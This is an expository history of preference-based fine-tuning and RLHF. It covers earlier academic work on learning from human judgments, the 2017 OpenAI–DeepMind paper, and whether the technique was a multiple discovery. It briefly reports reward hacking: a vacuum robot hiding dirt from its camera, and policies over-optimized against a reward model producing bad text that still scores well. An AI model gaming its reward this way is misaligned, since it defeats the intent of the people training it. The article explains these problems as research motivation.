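# Parallel development of preference-based fine-tuning at AI labs and universities

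## What preference-based fine-tuning is, and what would make it a multiple discovery

Preference-based fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on human judgments about which outputs are better. AI companies use it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI named as the training method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. Accounts of RLHF usually trace it to a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who were motivated by the safety of future AI systems. But academics in reinforcement learning, machine translation, summarization and dialogue were doing similar work, some of it earlier. Whether several groups made the same discovery, or one group made it and the rest followed, depends a good deal on how one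 defines the technique.

### What a pretrained language model does

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting a very large body of text, much of it from the web. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

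That procedure treats a request like any other text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through RLHF and other further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

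In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the hypothetical example of asking GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. He said it might produce theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the passage would continue on a random webpage. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with RLHF, produced a sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

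Users could already get better answers from GPT-3, for instance by placing a few worked examples before the request. Partly for this reason, and partly because the further training took less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert holds a similar view of light fine-tuning, but he thinks it fits the newest models less well because companies now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning after pretraining. If the unlocking view is roughly right for 2022, the technique could not have produced a ChatGPT before pretrained models had many abilities to unlock.

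### Imitation and reward

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model further to predict those answers token by token, without a reward or reinforcement learning. This helps, but it has known weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that such training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also pushes the model towards every example in the data, including the poor ones. Finally, it requires people who can write the examples. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognize good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it.

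Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a reward, a number that measures how well things turned out. The model being trained is called the policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. Lambert illustrates the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater more or less at random. Over many trials, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. With a language model, the situation is the user's request, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the language model. Each episode consists of one response and one reward.

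The thermostat's reward takes one line of code, but nobody can write a comparable line for "a good explanation for a six-year-old". Researchers in translation and summarization had long used automatic scores called BLEU and ROUGE, which measure a text's overlap with one written by a person, but Stiennon and colleagues cited several studies in which ROUGE tracked human opinion poorly. Asking a person to score every output during training would solve that problem but take far too much time, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano and colleagues noted. RLHF reduces this work by training a second model to predict people's judgments.

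### RLHF step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version behind InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as the canonical recipe. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts (the text a user gives the model), and three steps follow.

To collect comparisons, researchers have the policy generate several responses to the same prompt, and people, usually paid contractors called labelers, judge which are better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were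 almost as useful as scores on artificial test tasks. Comparisons are still noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed in about 60% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

**Fitting a reward model.** The reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives one number. Engineers usually make it from a copy of the language model, since judging text requires much of what producing it requires, and swap the last layer for one with a single output. They then adjust it until its scores account for the labelers' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

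$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and no difference gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

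Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so a surprising judgment changes the scores more than an expected one. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the same judgment equally well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the labelers' own example answers had an average score of zero.

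**Training the policy.** The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them without a labeler having to read them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. All three OpenAI language papers discussed here used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. Because the reward model is only an approximation learned from a limited range of text, a policy optimized too strongly for its scores can produce bad text that still scores well.

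The usual protection is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the model it started from. In the notation of Ziegler and colleagues:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose $r$ is 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log ratio, $\log(\pi(y|x)/\rho(y|x))$, is 5, which means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write this response. The reward after the penalty is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A plainer response with a score of 1.8 and a log ratio of 1 gets 1.7, so it ranks higher despite its lower score from the reward model. The penalty is called "KL" because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard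 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Ziegler and colleagues gave more than one reason for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also encourages variety. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, which means giving much the same response every time. In one of Ziegler's experiments, labelers judged only the style of a passage, and it was the penalty that kept the passage coherent and on topic.

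The whole cycle can then run again, with labelers comparing responses from the newer policy.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. These labelers came from the same pool that had supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the first group's tastes. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. In the same evaluations, GPT-3 did better with examples in its prompt, better still after supervised fine-tuning, and best after RLHF.

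### The five-part recipe

What made InstructGPT work was a combination, and its parts have different histories. They are:

1. a reward learned from human judgments;
2. reinforcement learning against that reward;
3. a pretrained language model as the starting point;
4. a KL penalty that holds the policy near that starting point;
5. use on open-ended requests, where one model has to handle whatever people ask.

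The fifth is less technical than the others and easy to overlook. A summarization system does one job, and its labelers need only one notion of quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained on requests that customers had typed into a test page for OpenAI's models, and over half of these called for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, the main tasks in academic test sets. Labelers preferred GPT-3 with plain supervised fine-tuning on the customer-style data to versions the team fine-tuned on two large collections of academic tasks.

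The 2017 paper had the first two parts on this list, applied to video games and simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues had the first four in 2019 but used them on narrow tasks, continuing a passage in a given style and summarizing. They credited the KL penalty to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, who had used it on music and dialogue. InstructGPT combined all five parts. A group outside OpenAI might have had a different combination of parts at a different date, so who had RLHF first depends on which parts count.

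Names don't reliably identify work on preference-based fine-tuning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), Christiano and colleagues used the older academic name, preference-based reinforcement learning, and the term RLHF came into use later, in papers from 2021 and 2022. Some preference-based fine-tuning also omits parts of the recipe. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates several responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

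### What counts as a multiple discovery

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the idea of multiple discovery its usual form. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he used the name "multiples" for similar discoveries by scientists who worked independently. A scientist who unknowingly repeats a finding from years before has also made a multiple. Merton built on a 1922 list in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had collected some 150 cases. Such cases suggested to him that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people have turned their attention to the problem.

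He went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, arguing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up the reasoning with the example of Darwin, saying that if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have. On that view, a lone discovery is one whose rivals gave up when they saw the result in print. This is hard to test because the rivals whose work would support it stopped before finishing.

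Three questions about preference-based fine-tuning need separate answers: whether others had the same method, whether they reached it independently, and when it would have appeared without the 2017 work.

Whether two groups discovered the same thing is usually a matter of degree. A classic example is the conservation of energy, which the historian Thomas Kuhn described in 1959 as a simultaneous discovery by twelve pioneers. A 2026 conference abstract, *Kuhn Revisited*, enlarges the group to twenty and refers to scientists who "grasped for themselves essential parts" of the concept. The five-part recipe is meant to capture this kind of partial overlap. A translation group that learned a reward from human ratings shared an important part of the recipe with OpenAI, even if it used no KL penalty and did not intend to build a general assistant.

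Judging independence requires evidence of who read whom, who worked with whom, and when each project began. A citation shows that the authors knew of the earlier work by the time they published, but not whether they got the idea from it. Shared authors are stronger evidence of a link. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper and all three of the OpenAI language papers above, so those four are one line of work and cannot count as separate discoveries.

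People who ask whether safety research sped up AI care most about when others would have developed preference-based fine-tuning, because Christiano and colleagues were partly motivated by the fear of misaligned AI, and OpenAI later credited the same line of research with making its commercial models much better at following instructions. If others would have developed the technique within months, safety researchers had little effect on the pace of AI, but if it would have taken others years, safety researchers helped capable assistants arrive sooner.

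The fact that two teams independently made the same discovery does not show that it had to happen when it did. Merton argued that a discovery would have happened anyway if a second scientist made it independently, but he added that this holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians see the people who solved a problem and seldom learn how many others tried and failed. With fewer people working on it, he wrote, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He also thought that one scientist of genius could do the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, so losing a strong team would delay a discovery rather than prevent it.

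The word "come" is also ambiguous. Merton observed that scientists have often published a new idea that everyone else missed until someone rediscovered it and it became part of shared scientific knowledge. The date when some group could have assembled the recipe may therefore be well before the date when a company would have trusted it enough to pay labelers and build a product around it. Anyone estimating the delay has to specify which date they mean.

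## Academic work on learning from preferences before 2017

Well before 2017, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning were using human judgments to train agents, here meaning robots or programs that act step by step in an environment. Early systems used a person's approval as the reward. Cobot, a software character in the online text world LambdaMOO, learned this way from users' feedback. Between 2009 and 2014, academics worked out two ideas central to RLHF: training a model to predict what a person would approve of, and using comparisons instead of scores. They tried these ideas on problems far simpler than writing text, and often without real people.

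### Learning a trainer's scores

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework meant to let people who cannot program train an agent by watching it and pressing one of two keys, for approval or disapproval. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's signal for any action in any situation, rather than using the key presses directly as a reward. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal, and it keeps using the model after the trainer stops pressing keys.

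The model is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers a programmer chose to describe a situation and an action. In Tetris, the features describe how placing a piece would change the board. Suppose the model predicts a signal of 0.2 for a placement and the trainer gives a signal of 1. The error is 0.8, and the program adjusts the weights so that its next prediction for a similar placement is higher.

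Timing feedback is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that each key press referred to what the car had done 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit among the actions in that window.

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and nineteen train Mountain Car agents. They told the Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes for the experiment itself. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game. One rival method cleared 5 lines at that stage and took about 120 games to reach 50. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

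The Tetris agents soon stopped improving, however. Most trainers quit by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better. Programs that searched for good policies automatically were slower to learn, making no progress in their first few hundred games, but they eventually outperformed the human-trained agents, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

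Like the five-part recipe, TAMER learns a reward from human judgments, but it omits the recipe's reinforcement learning against that reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer already considers an action's later consequences, so the agent can pick the action with the best predicted score without maximizing a total over time. This works only if the trainer can judge an action within moments. They left tasks with hidden or delayed results for future work.

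They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, allows for something like this. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that TAMER treats the trainer's signal as a rating of the action itself, while COACH treats it as a rating relative to the agent's current policy. A trainer might praise a beginner for a move and ignore the same move from an expert, which makes sense only if feedback is relative, as COACH assumes. MacGlashan and colleagues used feedback from real people, but their agent learned only during episodes in which the trainer gave feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this infeasible for video games, because an agent needs more play than any trainer could watch.

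### Comparing whole attempts

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) turned to comparisons in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* because of a problem in swarm robotics, where many small and possibly unreliable robots have to work together. The supervisor knows what she wants the swarm to achieve but not how each robot should behave, so she cannot write a reward function or demonstrate the behaviour. She can still judge which of two attempts went better.

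Their method repeats a cycle. The robot makes an attempt and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program fits a score to the rankings, searches for a policy that does well on the score, and has the robot demonstrate that policy next. To describe an attempt, the program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the share of time the robot spent in each. The score is a weighted sum of those shares:

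$$J(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the share of time in cluster $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that cluster. The program finds the smallest weights that put the better attempt at least one point ahead of the worse one in every ranked pair, with some allowance for inconsistent rankings. Suppose there are two clusters, "near a wall" and "in the open". In attempt A the robot spends 80% of its time near a wall and 20% in the open. In attempt B the shares are 30% and 70%, and the expert prefers B. Weights of −1 and 1 give A a score of −0.6 and B a score of 0.4, exactly one point apart. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but uses probabilities instead of a fixed gap.

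Between rankings, the robot tries out many candidate policies on its own. The learned score, plus a bonus for novelty, determines which one the expert sees. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert judged the candidates directly. When two simulated robots had to explore an arena together, the method reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. The "expert" was a programmed rule. In the maze, it preferred whichever attempt came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

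A second paper aimed to get more out of each comparison. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, started from the observation that many different weightings fit the rankings collected so far. Ideally, the program would show the expert the attempt $u$ with the highest value of

$$EUS(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max\left(J_w(u),\, J_w(u^*)\right)\right]$$

where $u^*$ is the best attempt so far and the average runs over all the weightings that still fit. Suppose two weightings are equally likely and the best attempt so far scores 3 under both. A risky new attempt scores 5 under one and 1 under the other. The expert would keep whichever is better, so the expected result is (5 + 3)/2 = 4. A safe attempt that scores 3.5 under both gives only 3.5, so the program should show the risky one. The exact calculation is intractable, and APRIL uses an approximation.

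The team tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a monthly drug dose and has to keep both tumour size and toxicity low. In both, about 15 comparisons were enough for APRIL to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. The team again used a rule to generate the comparisons, so that the experiments could be reproduced.

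By 2013 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag were working with a physical robot. Their paper *On-board Robot Interactive Training* described building a controller for the small e-puck robot from a human expert's preferences. *Interactive Robot Education* took up the problem that real experts make mistakes or lose interest. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) then gave the program an explicit model of the user's errors. The model assumed that the user always picks the better of two attempts if their true values differ by more than some threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line to 50% as the difference shrinks to zero.

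With this model and simulated users, the program needed about 30 comparisons to reach the target behaviour in a grid of 25 squares. It needed 2 comparisons to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to keep a bicycle upright. A Nao humanoid robot learned to reach a target state, such as a raised hand, after 10 comparisons in a version with 13 possible states and after 24 in a version with 20. The paper does not specify who or what judged the Nao's attempts.

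The team was also surprised to find in the grid experiments that the simulated user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's competence. The program then learned more slowly and kept showing similar poor attempts, which were hard to tell apart.

### Short clips

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), objected to asking experts to judge long attempts. Their expert instead compared two short clips that began from the same state. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, while those in the bicycle task lasted 300, only a few seconds of riding.

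Their program keeps a probability distribution over policies the expert might have in mind, rather than learning a reward. It assumes the expert tends to prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done. Each answer makes some policies more likely and others less. The program then looks for informative questions, for instance by drawing two policies from the distribution and finding a starting state where they would behave very differently.

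The team tested the method on Mountain Car, cart-pole, the bicycle, and a two-link robot that has to swing itself into a handstand. An automated expert with a hand-designed target policy answered the questions, and the program learned that policy in all four tasks. In Mountain Car, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The gain from choosing questions carefully was small for the bicycle and for the handstand, where 25 random questions were already enough.

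Akrour and colleagues replied in *Programming by Feedback* that short clips have a hidden drawback, because someone has to know which starting states are worth asking about. The bicycle experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports this. The bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does, so they started the clips near balance. Akrour and colleagues also conceded that long attempts make ranking errors more likely.

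### A field with a name

A German group had a different reason for using preferences. It argued, first in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) and then in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), that many numerical rewards are arbitrary. One example was an earlier study of cancer treatment that had assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. In robot soccer, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. Chess databases contain large amounts of non-numerical feedback from commentators, who mark moves as good, dubious or blunders.

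Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the reward with an ordering of trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that an agent goes through. The ordering can be partial, so if one treatment results in a smaller tumour and another is less toxic, the method can leave the two unranked instead of forcing a trade-off. Policies are harder to compare without an average reward, so the group had to adapt a statistical test of whether one distribution of outcomes is better than another.

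Their first implementation used no human judgments. The program tried each available action in simulation, followed the current policy to the end, and ranked the actions by their outcomes. It then learned to predict such rankings in new situations. The researchers reported advantages for this approach in two case studies, one on cancer treatment. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that the 2011 version still relied on knowing the reward.

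According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the French and German groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Their papers appeared in the same conference proceedings. This was a small multiple discovery by Merton's standard, but only a partial one, because one group ranked whole attempts by an expert's opinion and the other ranked single actions by simulated results.

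*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013), a survey for the workshop "Reinforcement Learning from Generalized Feedback: Beyond Numeric Rewards", offered a definition and a rough classification of the algorithms. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth and colleagues, 2017), which the journal received in December 2016, gave a much fuller account. Its co-authors included Akrour, who had by then moved to Darmstadt, and Fürnkranz.

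Wirth and colleagues restated the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem without its reward. In place of the reward they put the probability that an expert prefers one trajectory to another. They also sorted algorithms by what the program learns from the preferences:

- a policy directly, as in Wilson and colleagues' work;
- a model that predicts which of two options the expert prefers, as in the German group's rankings of actions;
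- a utility function that gives each option a numerical score, as in APRIL.

The reward model in RLHF is a utility function in this sense. Wirth and colleagues noted that a program with a utility function can often use conventional reinforcement learning to find a good policy. The first two parts of the five-part recipe were therefore one of the options recognized in the academic literature.

### What held the field back

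These systems needed only a few judgments because they had little to learn. An answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so fifteen answers can be enough to set the weights of a small linear score but not to train a neural network to judge a video game from the pixels on the screen. The researchers asked few questions because they expected experts to lose patience, and the small number of answers kept the models simple.

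Simple models depended on good features, which people usually had to supply. Knox and Stone described the Tetris board with features, and Wilson and colleagues took 20 features for the bicycle task from an earlier paper. Christiano and colleagues, who built on APRIL's approach and Wilson's use of clips, described the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded. That description fits the 2014 pole-balancing experiment better than the swarm research, in which the program built its own features by clustering sensor readings. Akrour and colleagues called the exponential growth in the number of clusters, as the clusters became finer, the main limitation of their 2011 method. Clustering worked for a robot with eight infra-red sensors but would not have worked for a camera image.

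The tasks stayed small for the same reasons. Mountain Car has two variables, position and speed, and the bicycle task has four. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the continuous problems in Akrour's work had four degrees of freedom, compared with dozens in their own simulated robots.

Giving feedback also took a lot of time, which the experiments tended to hide. An attempt in the maze lasted 2,000 steps, and a successful bicycle ride in *Programming by Feedback* lasted 30,000. A simulated expert can compare two attempts instantly, but a person has to watch them. Simulated experts also made the problem easier. A rule that prefers the car that reaches the top first is a reward function in another form, so these experiments tested whether a program could recover a goal that somebody had already written down. TAMER is better evidence that ordinary people can convey a goal, but its trainers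 scored single actions, and the researchers told them what counted as success.

### Motives

These researchers mostly wanted to make robots and learning programs easier to instruct. Knox and Stone hoped that lay users could teach agents the behaviour they prefer, and that agents would need fewer costly trials. They remarked that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers. Wilson and colleagues were interested in complex robots whose behaviour is easier to recognize than to demonstrate, and Akrour and colleagues wanted to program robot swarms. Their funders had similar interests. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation supported Knox and Stone's TAMER, the US Office of Naval Research supported Wilson and colleagues, and the European robotics project Symbrion paid for Akrour's position.

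The TAMER paper, Wilson's paper and Akrour's papers of 2011, 2012 and 2014 do not cite work on the risks of advanced AI. The closest link is in the 2017 survey, where Wirth and colleagues listed four reasons why rewards are hard to design. The first was "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high reward without doing the intended task. Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. For this they cited a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Amodei also co-wrote the 2017 preferences paper. The survey was revised in November 2017, after the preferences paper was out, so the citation may be a late addition. The other three reasons were practical: rewards have to guide learning as well as define the goal, some outcomes seem to call for an infinite penalty, and designers often do not know how to weigh one objective against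 another.

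## The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers

Paul Christiano came to the subject because he was worried about advanced AI, not because he wanted to program robots. In a June 2017 paper, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural networks to play Atari video games and move simulated robots, using people's choices between short video clips as the only guide to the goal. Their method was close to earlier academic ones, but they applied it to much harder tasks and tested it with real people as well as simulated ones.

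### Origins

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. He collected his early ideas in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he wrote with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

In one post, *Human in the counterfactual loop*, he imagined an AI system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery and makes too many decisions for anyone to review. The system randomly sends each decision to a person with a small probability, say 0.001%. Otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction, so one person could oversee a warehouse full of machines.

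Another post, *Efficient feedback*, is closer to RLHF. Christiano's example was a system that answers questions in ordinary language. People rate the system's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and that model trains the question-answering system while both continue to learn. He preferred this to training on human-written answers, which does not reward a good answer that differs from the human one and cannot teach the system to outperform the people who wrote them. He was unsure whether the second model should give scores or make comparisons. One advantage of comparisons was that people could become stricter as the answers improved, without readjusting a scale.

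He related this proposal to active learning and semi-supervised learning, two standard branches of machine learning, but did not mention the work of Akrour or Wilson. He may have reached the basic idea on his own and found the academic papers on preferences later. The omission is weak evidence, since people rarely list everything they have read in a blog post. The post does show that he had language in mind before he worked on video games.

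Christiano did not think human ratings alone would make advanced AI safe. He expected people to have trouble judging systems more capable than themselves and wanted to study remedies, such as giving the judges AI assistants. Every remedy he had in mind required training on expensive human judgments. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought such training was impractical, so they took little interest in the harder problems that would come after it.

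When Paul Christiano started at OpenAI, he considered using a program to supply the judgments, to show that an AI system could learn from a practical number of them. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using human feedback right away would be more compelling.

Amodei and Christiano had already worked together on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed five research problems related to accidents with AI, some of which come from giving a system the wrong objective. Amodei was then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley.

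In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues continued this line of thought with the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple hand-written reward for such a task would be prone to reward hacking. They connected this difficulty with concerns about misaligned AI, citing the 2016 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), opened with the same concern and presented the method as a step towards safe AI. The press also presented it that way, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

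### How the system learned

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy, a neural network, played the game or moved the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to get more reward from the reward model.
2. The system cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person, who chose the better one.
3. The reward model, also a neural network, learned from all the choices collected so far.

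The person could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. The contractors who gave most of the feedback had a short description of each task, with instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes.

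The reward model gives a score to every step, although people only judge whole clips. The team linked the two by using the total for each clip as its score in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$S_i = \sum_t \hat r(o^i_t, a^i_t)$$

Here $S_i$ is the total for clip $i$, and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for what the agent observed ($o$) and did ($a$) at step $t$. An Atari clip had 25 steps. If the predicted reward averages 0.10 per step in one clip and 0.06 in the other, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. Fitting the model to many such choices can identify which moments people liked, and the policy then gets a reward at every step.

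People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the 73% in the example to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%. The adjustment matters more when the clips' totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 points, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so one mistaken answer would produce a training penalty of 10. The adjustment keeps that chance from falling below 5% and the penalty from exceeding 3.

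The team used an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their predictions after putting them on the same scale. To choose which clips to show people, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the models' predictions varied most. For example, an answer should be more useful if the models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning than if all three give it 90%. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and wrote that the system would ideally estimate how useful each answer would be, citing APRIL as an example.

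The researchers also removed clues to the goal. Normally a simulation stops when a robot falls over, which reveals something about the robot's task to the learning program. The team removed such endings and covered the score on the Atari screen with a black box.

The researchers used existing reinforcement learning algorithms with mostly standard settings. They used trust region policy optimization, published in 2015, for the robots and advantage actor-critic, published in 2016, for the games. Academics working on preferences in 2012 did not have these algorithms.

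### Robots and video games

The researchers tried eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged "hopper" move to the right and balancing a pendulum. Each task had a reward function, which the team hid from the agent and used to measure the results. They compared training on human choices with training directly on the reward, and with training on the choices of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward.

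About 700 comparisons, which take a person less than an hour at three to five seconds each, were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. On the task with a four-legged "ant" robot, human answers worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The ant's built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful.

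Agents trained with 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to success, as well as success itself.

The Atari tasks were harder. The team used seven games and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. In most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer program answers. Training on the program's answers brought the agents close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider, Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved substantially but did not reach that level.

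Human feedback failed in Qbert, where the agent could not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. It did best in Enduro, a driving game in which the player must pass other cars. An agent that acts at random almost never passes a car, so it rarely gets points to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the game's own score.

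DeepMind's announcement describes these results a little differently from the paper. In the announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the Enduro result superhuman and wrote that the system failed completely in Qbert and Breakout. In the paper, the Enduro result is only comparable to that of DQN, an earlier DeepMind algorithm, and Breakout agents trained on the program's answers scored 20 to 50 points.

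The comparison between people and the program is also less certain than it looks. The researchers averaged three to five runs for the program but did only one run per task with human feedback, and deep reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

Like the tasks in most of the earlier academic experiments, these had goals that were already written down, so the team also taught three behaviours for which the environments had no reward. In the best known, the hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. In that time, the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with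 other cars instead of passing them.

The researchers gave the feedback for these three behaviours themselves and judged the results by watching them, so this is a demonstration rather than a measurement. OpenAI also published a hand-written reward for the backflip, which took the researchers two hours to write, although the paper described it as unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviours. The reward fits in a few lines of code and mainly rewards backward rotation, with smaller terms for height and other movements. The robot learned to flip with it, though less elegantly than with human feedback.

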